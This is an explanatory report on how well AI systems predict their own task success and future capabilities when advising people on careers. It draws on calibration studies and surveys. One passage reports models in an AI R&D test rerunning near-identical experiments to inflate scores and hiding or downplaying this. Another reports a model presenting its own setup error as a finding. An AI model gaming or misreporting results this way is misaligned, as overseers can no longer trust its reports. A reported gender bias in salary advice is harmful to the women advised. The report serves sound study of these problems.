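# Can AI systems forecast their own future capabilities well enough to advise people?

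## What a career question asks an AI system to predict

When a first-year university student asks a chatbot whether to train as an accountant, a good answer includes a forecast about AI. The student will graduate in about 2030 and then work for decades, and their career will depend on how much accounting AI systems do in those years, how well and how cheaply. Because the chatbot is itself an AI system, it is partly forecasting what its own successors will do. Research on whether AI systems can forecast AI well enough to advise people is still new. It draws on computer science, labour economics and, for evaluating forecasts, meteorology.

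Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. In training, the model repeatedly guesses the next fragment of a document, and software adjusts the model to improve the guesses. Further training turns it into a system that answers questions. The training text includes little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. The training text for a model with a cutoff in early 2026 therefore includes a lot about the models of 2024 and 2025 but almost nothing about the model itself, because nobody had yet tested it and published the results. If the chatbot searches the web, it can fill some of that gap.

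The student's question has five parts. The first is what AI can do now. Researchers usually measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. A benchmark might contain 500 bookkeeping problems with known answers, of which one model solves 430 and another 310. The second part is what successor models (later and usually more capable ones, from the same developer or another) will do by 2030 and for some years after, since the student needs a job that lasts beyond graduation.

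The system must next predict which of an accountant's tasks those abilities cover. Matching invoices to payments is different work from telling a client that the business is insolvent. Economists summarize this coverage as an exposure score, a rating of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared six published sets of these scores and one of their own, and found large differences; different chatbots also give accountants different scores.

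The system must then predict the effect on jobs and pay, and an exposure score is not enough for that. If AI makes a set of accounts cheaper, small firms may buy more of them, and demand for accountants can rise if each set still takes some of an accountant's time. Steele and Cruz make this point at length.

Last, the AI system has to judge which career suits this particular student, given their debts, talents and interests. This is more a judgement than a forecast, and chatbots can be biased when they make it. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four leading models to advise male and female job candidates, who were otherwise equivalent, on negotiating an offer. The models recommended lower salary targets for the women. They also ranked flexibility, caregiving and well-being higher for women, and money, mobility and advancement higher for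 men. The study tested advice on negotiating an offer, not on choosing a degree, but a chatbot that infers a student's sex from a name could easily skew its career advice in the same way.

Everything up to jobs and pay forms a chain, in which each estimate takes the earlier ones as given. Suppose the chatbot concludes that there will be fewer junior accounting jobs in 2032. It is 90% sure of its picture of today's models. If that picture is right, it is 70% sure of its forecast of their successors; if that holds too, 80% sure which tasks they will cover; and if all of that holds, 60% sure that employers will respond by hiring fewer juniors. The chance that the whole argument is right is

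0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.30.

Although each link is more likely right than wrong, the chance that all of them hold is only 30%. The conclusion is more likely than that, because junior jobs could also shrink for reasons outside the argument, such as a recession or offshoring. If they shrink in a quarter of the cases where a link fails, the total probability is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25, or about 0.48. That is well below the 90% confidence the chatbot started with.

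### How many people ask

Nobody has a good count of how many people ask chatbots which careers will survive AI. Surveys have covered related questions, but many come from organisations that are selling something or defending a service.

Southeastern Oklahoma State University's *Would You Let ChatGPT Choose Your Career?* gives a widely reported figure of 34% for the share of 1,000 Americans surveyed who had used an AI tool for a career-related decision. The university sells online degrees to career changers, and Risepoint, the company that ran the survey, didn't explain how it found respondents. The 34% includes people who used AI to write résumés and cover letters, which was the most common use (43%) and involves no advice on what career to pick. Another 28% explored new roles, and 19% looked for well-paid jobs in high demand.

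*A quarter of Gen Zers have followed ChatGPT's career advice* (Coacci, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, reported that "just 3% have regrets". But that 3% is a share of all the Gen Z respondents, most of whom had not followed such advice. Another 25% had followed it and were glad, so about one in nine of those who followed the advice had regrets. The survey included only about 210 members of Gen Z, so only about six people had regrets, which is too few to rely on either figure.

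The British numbers are somewhat firmer. *Careers advice and confidence* (2026), from Prospects Luminate, the research arm of a careers website, reports that 26% of A-level students (mostly aged 16 to 18) sought careers advice from AI tools in 2025, while 64% went to teachers and 56% to family. Of those who used AI, 83% found it helpful, compared with 84% for careers professionals, though a 17-year-old cannot yet know whether the advice was right. The figures come from Prospects Luminate's *Early Careers Survey 2026* (2026), which had 4,990 respondents, ranging from school pupils to graduates. For its *Early Careers Survey 2025* (2025), Prospects Luminate surveyed users of its own website, who were already looking for careers help. If it recruited the same way in 2026, the 26% may not hold for teenagers in general.

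AI use looks more common in choosing where and what to study. UCAS, the charity that handles British university applications, surveyed over 4,000 registered students in November 2025 for *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026). Of those who used AI, 48% had explored higher education options with it, and careers came fourth among the topics they asked about. Only 10% trusted AI with important decisions, and 8% of those exploring options with it said they would drop a university after a negative answer. UCAS offers its own guidance, so it has reason to welcome the finding that students still want official sources.

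In the United States, EAB's *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026) found that the share of students using AI in their college search rose from 26% in spring 2025 to 46%, and that 18% of respondents had removed a college from consideration because of something in AI-generated search results. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap between the 8% who would and the 18% who did may mean that students rely on AI more than they expect to.

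Conversation logs record what people ask AI systems without relying on anyone's memory. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they personally should do. Career questions made up 26% of those, or roughly 10,000 conversations, which is 1.5% of the filtered sample. The data cover only Claude users, an automated grader sorted the conversations, and the transcripts end before anyone takes a job or turns one down.

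*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) has the best sample of the surveys but the least information on this point. The Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, representing all US adults, found that about half use chatbots. The main uses it lists range from searching for information to companionship and don't include career advice.

Perhaps a fifth to two fifths of the young people in these samples have used a chatbot for a career decision, loosely defined, but we don't know how many of them wanted a forecast. Forecasts about AI, whatever their source, are already affecting students' choices. In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, a survey of 3,801 US students from an opt-in online panel in October 2025, 16% said they had already changed their major because of AI's potential impact.

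### How to score a forecast

People can grade a forecast only if it names an event, a date and a probability. "AI may transform accounting" can't be graded because it can never turn out false. People also have to agree on how to grade forecasts, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that weather forecasters had been arguing about this for more than half a century. The most familiar measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

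Here are five invented forecasts that a chatbot might have made in 2026 about the end of 2028, with invented outcomes.

| By the end of 2028, an AI system will... | Probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sort a small firm's invoices without correction | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| prepare a simple tax return without errors | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| close a small firm's monthly books unaided | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
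| find planted fraud as often as an auditor does | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| sign a company audit with a regulator's approval | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 1.07, nearly all of it from two bad misses. Dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.214.

Whether 0.214 is a good score depends on how hard the questions were, which is why meteorologists compare a forecast with a simple standard. *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972) lists the usual ones, including climatology (the long-run average for the place and season) and persistence (tomorrow will be like today). Outside meteorology, the counterpart of climatology is the base rate, the share of similar events that happen. Three of the five events happened here, so a forecaster who answered 60% every time would have scored 0.24. The chatbot did about 11% better. This comparison slightly favors the base rate, because nobody in 2026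 could have known it would be 60%. A fair test would use the base rate from earlier cases.

The Brier score mixes two abilities that are worth separating. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes: of the things given 70%, about 70% happen. To check it, sort the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities. The three high ones average 80%, and 67% of those events happened, a gap of 13 points. The two low ones average 25%, and half of those events happened, a gap of 25 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group counting in proportion to its size:

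3/5 × 0.13 + 2/5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.18.

The chatbot's high probabilities were too high and its low ones too low. But with only a handful of forecasts, like these five, the calibration error depends mostly on how we group them. Putting all five in one group lowers the error to 0.02, because the average probability (58%) almost matches the share of events that happened (60%). Putting each forecast in its own group raises it to 0.38.

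The other ability is discrimination, giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. To measure it, we pair each event that happened with each that did not, which makes six pairs here. The chatbot gave the higher probability to the event that happened in five of them, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing at random would give 0.5. Statisticians get the same number from a graph called the ROC curve. Glahn (2004) complained that a textbook on forecast verification relied too heavily on that curve, which does not measure calibration.

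The example supports his claim. Halving all five probabilities doesn't change their order, so discrimination is still 0.83, but the Brier score rises to 0.30, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. A chatbot like that could still rank careers from safest to riskiest for the student, but its percentages would be useless.

### What "well enough to advise" could mean

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Quality, which all these scores measure, is how well forecasts match events. Consistency is how well forecasts match what the forecaster believes. The Brier score encourages consistency. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100%. Value, which is what the student wants, is the benefit people get from using a forecast to make decisions.

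A modest standard for an AI system's forecast is to beat the student's own guess. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, found that 84% of respondents at Dartmouth, a selective American college, see AI as changing the jobs in their intended field rather than eliminating them. They may be right, but they already want these careers, which could bias their forecasts, so even a fairly mediocre chatbot could improve on them.

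A different test is whether a chatbot forecasts better than a simple rule. The student could assume that AI will improve over the next four years about as much as it did over the last four, or that the number of accountants will keep changing at its recent rate. These rules take almost no effort to apply. If the chatbot's detailed answer is no more accurate, the detail only makes it longer and perhaps more authoritative than it deserves to be.

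The test closest to Murphy's value is whether the forecast changes the decision for the better. Suppose the student would give up accountancy for nursing only if the chance of a collapse in junior jobs were above 70% (the right threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be). If a chatbot correctly moves the student's estimate from 40% to 55%, the student is better informed but makes the same choice. If it says 80% when the evidence supports 55%, the student switches to nursing for a bad reason. This can happen even when the chatbot's forecasts for a hundred other occupations are more accurate on average than the student's.

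## Estimating which tasks the current model can complete

To advise the accounting student, a chatbot first has to estimate what AI can do today, and it has little evidence for this. Its training text mostly describes older models, and an ordinary conversation doesn't show it how its past attempts to reconcile bank accounts turned out. If it tells the student that AI can already do most bookkeeping, it is giving an estimate that could be far off.

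To check such an estimate, an evaluator first collects tasks with a clear test of success, such as 100 sets of monthly accounts that an accountant has already closed correctly. The evaluator shows the model each task and, before it starts, asks for the probability that it would succeed, which is its in-advance confidence. The model then does the task in a fresh conversation, and the evaluator grades the result. If the model's in-advance confidence averages 80% and it succeeds on 55% of the tasks, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

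Most research on AI confidence has looked at how models rate answers they have already written. But when a student seeking career advice asks a chatbot whether it could close a company's books, the chatbot has not attempted the task and so has no answer to rate.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know", and showed that language models can predict, before answering, which questions they will get right. This works for questions such as naming the capital of France, where a model either has the fact or lacks it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) extended the idea to P(IS), the probability that "I succeed", for jobs such as fixing a bug through a long series of edits, commands and tests. Most of an accountant's work is closer to this kind of multi-step job than to recalling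 a fact.

### Telling easy tasks from hard ones

Here are six invented in-advance estimates for accounting tasks, with invented results.

| Task | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Match invoices to payments | 95% | success |
| Prepare the monthly payroll | 90% | success |
| Reconcile a bank account | 90% | failure |
| Draft a tax return | 85% | failure |
| Summarize the cash flow | 80% | success |
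| Find a planted error in the ledger | 70% | failure |

Researchers usually call the pairwise score for discrimination AUROC, short for the area under the ROC curve. Three successes and three failures make nine pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the success was given the higher probability and as half if the two tie. The invoices were given a higher probability than all three failures, which adds 3. The payroll was above two failures and tied with the bank account, which adds 2.5, and the cash flow was above only the planted error, which adds 1. The total is 6.5 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.72. Answering 99% for every task would score 0.5, the same as guessing, because every pair would tie.

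This model's estimates average 85%, but it completed only half the tasks, so it is overconfident by 35 points. Subtracting 35 points from every estimate would correct the average and lower the Brier score from 0.35 to 0.22, but the AUROC would stay at 0.72 because the order of the tasks wouldn't change. Overconfidence is therefore easier to fix than an inability to tell easy tasks from hard ones, which subtraction can't correct.

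### Predicting success on programming tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on whether models can predict which tasks they will complete. All three used programming tasks, because automatic tests can show whether a program works. The first used BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 short Python tasks. The prompt warned the model that a wrong prediction of success could have very serious consequences, and asked it to give its chance of success as a percentage and nothing else. The model wrote the code in a separate conversation.

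Every model tested, from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail, as measured by AUROC. Newer and larger models were not generally less overconfident or better at making this distinction. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve too, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several models from the other families.

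Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off for this experiment and the next. Reasoning models write hidden working before they answer, and on a short task that working could include the whole solution, so the model would give its estimate after attempting the task. Switching reasoning off was sensible, but it means the results apply to models that answer straight away, while the strongest chatbots normally reason first.

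In the second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row, each for one Python task. Success earned $1 in pretend money, failure cost $1 and declining cost nothing. The model decided whether to accept each offer and estimated its probability of success. The prompt included earlier offers, decisions and results, along with an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

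Barkan and colleagues built the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with some substitutions for two models released later. Each sequence had nine offers, and the experiment used each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks once, so half of all offers were solvable. Accepting every offer would break even on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of $4.50 per sequence. Success is probably easier to predict on tasks that every model solves or every model fails than on borderline ones, so this test was, if anything, an easy one.

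When success earns $1 and failure loses $1, a model's estimated chance of success, p, implies an expected gain of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars from accepting an offer. An estimate of 80% implies a gain of 60 cents. But the actual chance of success averaged 50% across the offers, so a model that estimates 80% every time will accept every offer and earn nothing overall.

GPT-4.1's estimates and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved a lot, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet. The models that improved made money mainly by declining more offers, and became only slightly better at telling winnable offers from losing ones. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, although about half the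 attempts recorded in the prompt had failed.

The models' decisions, given their estimates, were roughly rational. Each model fairly consistently accepted offers when its estimate was above some threshold and declined them below it, and the thresholds fit an agent that maximizes expected utility. They also imply aversion to risk. Take a model with no winnings so far that accepts only above 70% (an invented threshold). At exactly 70% it is indifferent between accepting and declining. Write u(x) for the value its choices place on having x dollars, and set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Then

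0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) ≈ −2.3.

In its choices, a one-dollar loss counts 2.3 times as much as a one-dollar gain. With that weighting, a small drop in confidence can turn many acceptances into refusals, as happened with Sonnet 3.5. If the pattern carries over to career advice, the chatbot's estimate of what AI can do needs fixing more than its reasoning from that estimate.

For longer work, Barkan and colleagues used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which require a model to fix a problem in existing code. The model worked as an agent, running commands and seeing the results through software called a scaffold. It could make up to 70 of these tool calls, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually fixing the problem.

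For most of the ten models, the estimates didn't improve as the work went on, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their estimates rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so their discrimination improved at first and then fell below where it had started. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The four models that ran with reasoning on did about as well as the others or worse, which is some evidence that the lack of reasoning didn't cause the overconfidence in the first two experiments.

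### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes about 107 lines across four files. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success at different points. Before the attempt, the second agent could read the code but not run or change anything, and afterwards it could inspect the finished fix. In another version, the prompt told it to look for bugs in the fix before giving its estimate.

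The table gives the average estimates that Kaddour and colleagues obtained, with the AUROC in parentheses.

| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

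The overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance. With 100 tasks, chance might move a 35% success rate by about nine points in either direction, but the gap between 35% and 73% is 38 points.

The discrimination results are much less certain. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval on the AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. All three models discriminated slightly better before seeing the finished fix than after an ordinary review of it, even though the reviewing agent had more information. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts from how hard the task was. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand, noting that the fix depended on a setting whose exact name it couldn't look up. After reading a tidy piece of code, it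 raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

Predicting a model's average success rate for every task would have been more accurate than any of these estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of its tasks, and answering 35% every time gives a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.23, where lower is better. The model's own estimates scored 0.33 before the work, 0.40 after it and 0.31 after the search for bugs. The same method also beats Gemini's and Claude's estimates, whichever way the researchers asked for them. The comparison favors this method a little, because it takes the success rate from the same tasks, but the gaps are wide. For a student, a measured success rate on similar tasks is a better guide than the model's own estimate.

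Asking several chatbots may not help either. Before starting work, the three models agreed on whether a task would succeed or fail in 87% of cases (counting any estimate over 50% as a prediction of success). They agreed because they were all too optimistic, and only 13% of their shared predictions were right.

The estimates fell during the work. Claude Opus 4.5's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below its actual success rate. Estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drops did little to show which tasks would fail. Barkan and colleagues found the opposite with the Claude Sonnet models, whose estimates rose as they worked. The two experiments used different Claude models and tasks, and Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read the record of the work. Any of these differences could explain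 the conflicting results. How estimates change during a task seems to depend a lot on how people ask for them.

### How long the work will take

Employers want to know how long AI will take to do a task, as well as whether it can do it, because time affects cost. Coding agents are bad at predicting how long they will take. In one experiment, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex tasks from ProgramBench, which involve rebuilding a program from its compiled version and its documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes and took 17.5.

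Claude's apparent calibration here was mostly luck. Claude and GPT-5.5 both tended to guess around an hour and a half whatever the task, and Claude's runs happened to average about that long. On its shorter runs, Claude's predictions were as far off as GPT-5.5's.

On a broader set of tasks from 18 benchmarks, Claude Fable 5 overestimated its running time by a factor of about 3 on successful runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of about 10. The errors were worst on short tasks. When the researchers asked how long a skilled human would need, both models gave estimates three to four times longer than those for themselves. The models may start from human working times, which are common in their training text, and not reduce them enough.

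A chatbot can be too optimistic about whether AI will finish a job and too pessimistic about how long it will take. The two errors don't cancel out. An agent that fails two tasks in three but takes only 17 minutes on each may be worth running several times if its results are quick to check, but probably not if an accountant has to spend an hour checking each attempt.

### Newer models judging their own work

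The models in the two main studies are now about a year old. Most newer evidence is about how models evaluate work they have already done. That is a different skill from predicting success, but a model that can't detect its failures afterward is unlikely to predict them well.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been testing models on its own staff's work. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about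 the models. A human researcher could make the same mistake, but should check why so many answers were blank.

A month later, with stronger models, Hong (2026) also found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Models may also be poor judges of who does the work better. According to Kaddour and colleagues, Chen and colleagues showed in *Beyond the Surface* (2025) that a model can prefer its own answer even when that answer is objectively worse. If the student's chatbot rates AI-written accounts above an accountant's better ones, it will overstate how much of the accountant's job AI can do.

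Favoritism can't fully explain overconfidence, though. Kaddour and colleagues had models judge 25 of their own fixes and 25 from a rival, and both GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro were overconfident about both sets. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates were 23 points higher on average for its own fixes, while Gemini 3 Pro's were 19 points higher for GPT's fixes.

AI models sometimes knowingly inflate their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a new method for training AI models. Neither came close to matching a human-written method published earlier. Both reran almost identical experiments so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and their working showed that they recognized this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol didn't mention them at all,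 so people had to check every result. If reports like these become public, later chatbots may repeat them as facts about what AI can do.

Developers publish some evidence in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic described the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The model tended to overrate how original small variations on existing work were. This finding came from an exercise in biology and chemistry that didn't compare predicted and actual success, so it doesn't give a rate of overconfidence.

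Models generally overestimate their own performance, but there is at least one exception. In the ProgramBench experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their final scores by about 20% on average. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its scores, typically by more than 10%, while GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes estimated a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. The change in Claude may be real, or it may come from how the question was asked. The researchers asked the older models for a score at the end of the task prompt and the newer ones in a separate message, where "How well did you do?" can sound like a hint that something went wrong.

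### Correcting the estimates

The simplest way to reduce a model's overconfidence is to put its past results in the prompt. Barkan and colleagues tested this under favorable conditions in their job-offer experiment, where models got immediate feedback on every task they accepted and a reminder to use it. This helped some models a lot and others hardly at all, and all of them remained at least somewhat overconfident. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) similarly reported that models that repeatedly played a complex board game showed little sign of learning from experience. This is a guess, but a chatbot might make better use of a table of success rates than of its own scattered history.

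Recalibration corrects a model's estimates without changing the model. Subtracting 35 points from the six accounting estimates was a crude version. The standard method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to past estimates and outcomes, then uses the curve to make new estimates more realistic. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made after doing the work, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01.

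That number overstates what recalibration achieved, because answering 35% to every task would have had a calibration error of zero on the same sample. The original estimates had an AUROC of 0.58, so they held little information about which tasks would succeed, and recalibration can't add any. Recalibration also needs results from the same model on similar tasks. A discount based on Claude Opus 4.8's inflated scores could have made Opus 5's estimates worse, and a correction fitted to programming may be wrong for tax returns.

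Asking a model to find bugs can add information because it has to look harder. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, an agent reviewed a one-line fix to a library catalogue that turned out to fail. The agent called the fix plausible and gave it an 85% chance of working. When instructed to find problems, the reviewing agent noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

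Across all 100 tasks, the benefit of searching for bugs depended on the model. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. But for GPT, the search lowered estimates by 11 points on successful fixes and 12 on failed ones, which is about the same as subtracting a constant. Platt scaling does that better at almost no cost. Estimates dropped by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures for Claude, and by 5 and 18 for Gemini, so for those two models the search may have found real faults. These differences are not statistically significant either. The bug search cost about twice as much as an ordinary review, at 52 cents a task instead of 23. It also needs finished work to examine, which a chatbot answering a career question doesn't have.

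Ratings other than confidence can also help predict whether a model will fail at a task. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including the effort the task took and their ability to do it. Effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. Using the best single rating for each model raised AUROC by about 7 to 10 points over confidence alone, though some of that gain is guaranteed because confidence is one of the seven ratings to choose from. Effort worked best for tasks that need reasoning, while ability and confidence worked best for recalling facts. Most of the ratings came after the attempt, but the researchers also found that asking about these qualities beforehand gave more reliable signals. The student may therefore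 learn more by asking the model how much work it would take to close the accounts than by asking whether it could.

Developers can also train a model to give better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which had to complete simulated household tasks by typing commands. At each step the model stated a confidence c that it would finish the task. Once the outcome Y was known (1 for success, 0 for failure), it received a reward of

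1 − (c − Y)²,

which is one minus the squared difference in the Brier score, so on average the model earns most by stating its true chance of success. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, without hurting performance on the tasks.

The trained model mainly learned to predict which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at predicting which of two attempts at the same task would succeed. That is a serious limitation for someone supervising an agent, but not for a student who wants to know whether AI can do payroll. More importantly, the experiment didn't test whether training on simulated chores improves predictions about accounting tasks, or whether it helps a model many times larger.

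The surest way to find out whether a model can complete a task is to have it try. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best score rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, so results like these go out of date quickly. The researchers also tried using AI judges to save money, but found that these couldn't replace the human evaluators.

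Paying people to grade the work is expensive, so samples are small and the resulting estimates are imprecise. If a model closes the books correctly for 14 out of 20 firms, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. With 70 out of 100 firms, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. The firms also need to resemble the ones the student might work for, including those with disorganized records.

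A chatbot can't run 100 audits during a conversation, but it can search for results others have measured, check which model they tested and when, and start from that success rate. If nobody has measured the task, the chatbot's own estimate is probably too high, and the experiments on programming give only a rough idea of how much to lower it.

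## Checking where a model's beliefs about AI come from

When a chatbot tells the accounting student that AI still struggles with tax returns, it may be repeating a 2024 article from its training text, following a developer's instruction or summarizing a web page it has just found. It might also be drawing on some knowledge of its own abilities. These sources differ a lot in how recent and reliable they are, but the answer can read the same regardless of which one it came from.

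### Training text

Without search, a model gets most of its picture of AI from text that people wrote before its training cutoff, and that text is mainly about earlier models. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. A student who asks Haiku about AI in December 2026 gets a picture at least 17 months old. The Remote Labor Index showed that results can go out of date within months, so a picture that old can be badly wrong.

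A model's knowledge often thins out well before its cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and looked for dates at which the scores dropped. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The model's knowledge does end at about the cutoff Anthropic states, January 2025, but it refused to answer nearly half the questions about the preceding two years. People also keep writing about events for years, so the last months before any cutoff have had the least coverage.

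A model's knowledge also seems to end at different dates for different types of fact. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated financial facts, such as US inflation in June 2023. Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance on facts after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. Pęzik and colleagues used news events to test the same model and put its cutoff at October 2023. Both findings could be right, because far more pages report a major news story than a month's exchange rate. Similarly, a chatbot may know that a company launched a new model but not how well that model did on a bookkeeping test.

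Models are also unreliable about what they know. In the financial test, GPT-5 answered 76% of the harder questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. When it said it didn't know, it was still right 61% of the time, against about 27% for guessing. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then "guessed" the correct $55.51. Its claims to know were more reliable, since it was right 95% of the time when it made them. Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite mistake and kept claiming knowledge for almost two years past the point where its accuracy fell to chance.

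Several chatbots may agree because they learned from the same text. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that AI systems consistently estimate the risk from AI at about 10%, although people disagree widely about it. The models may be averaging what people have published. If they do the same with accounting, agreement among five chatbots is closer to evidence from one source than from five.

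### Updates after the cutoff

Developers can add newer information through further training or through a system prompt, which is text that the software puts before the user's first message. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Fable 5 names the company's most recent models. The Claude Opus 5 prompt, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, describes events involving export controls and states that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". Such a prompt can correct a chatbot that names a two-year-old model as the latest, but a list of product names doesn't show how often models succeed at payroll or tax returns. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these updates don't apply to the Claude API, which other companies use to build their own products. A university careers service that builds a chatbot with the API has to supply the date and the list of models itself.

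Telling a model the date may change less than one would expect. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured which year a model treats as current in two ways, by asking it and by having it continue a phrase such as "In 2025 there". If "was" or "were" is more likely to come next, the model is treating 2025 as past. If "is", "are" or "will" is more likely, it is treating 2025 as present or future. The current year implied by the model's grammar is the first year for which the present and future verbs are more likely. In 13 models that had only had their initial training, this year differed from the training cutoff by an average of ten months. The year that models name when asked comes mainly from later training.

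The researchers then put "The current year is..." into the system prompt of OLMo2-1B, a small model they had trained to use such a line, and tried every year from 1900 to 2250. The model output the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. When the prompt gave 2041, for example, the model output 2041 but used verb tenses that fit 2024.

The 1.7% comes from one very small model and shouldn't be applied to chatbots in general. In nine other models, the verbs matched the stated year for 0.3% to 53.3% of the years tried. Further training on text with shifted years moved the verbs to the right year in only one of eight attempts.

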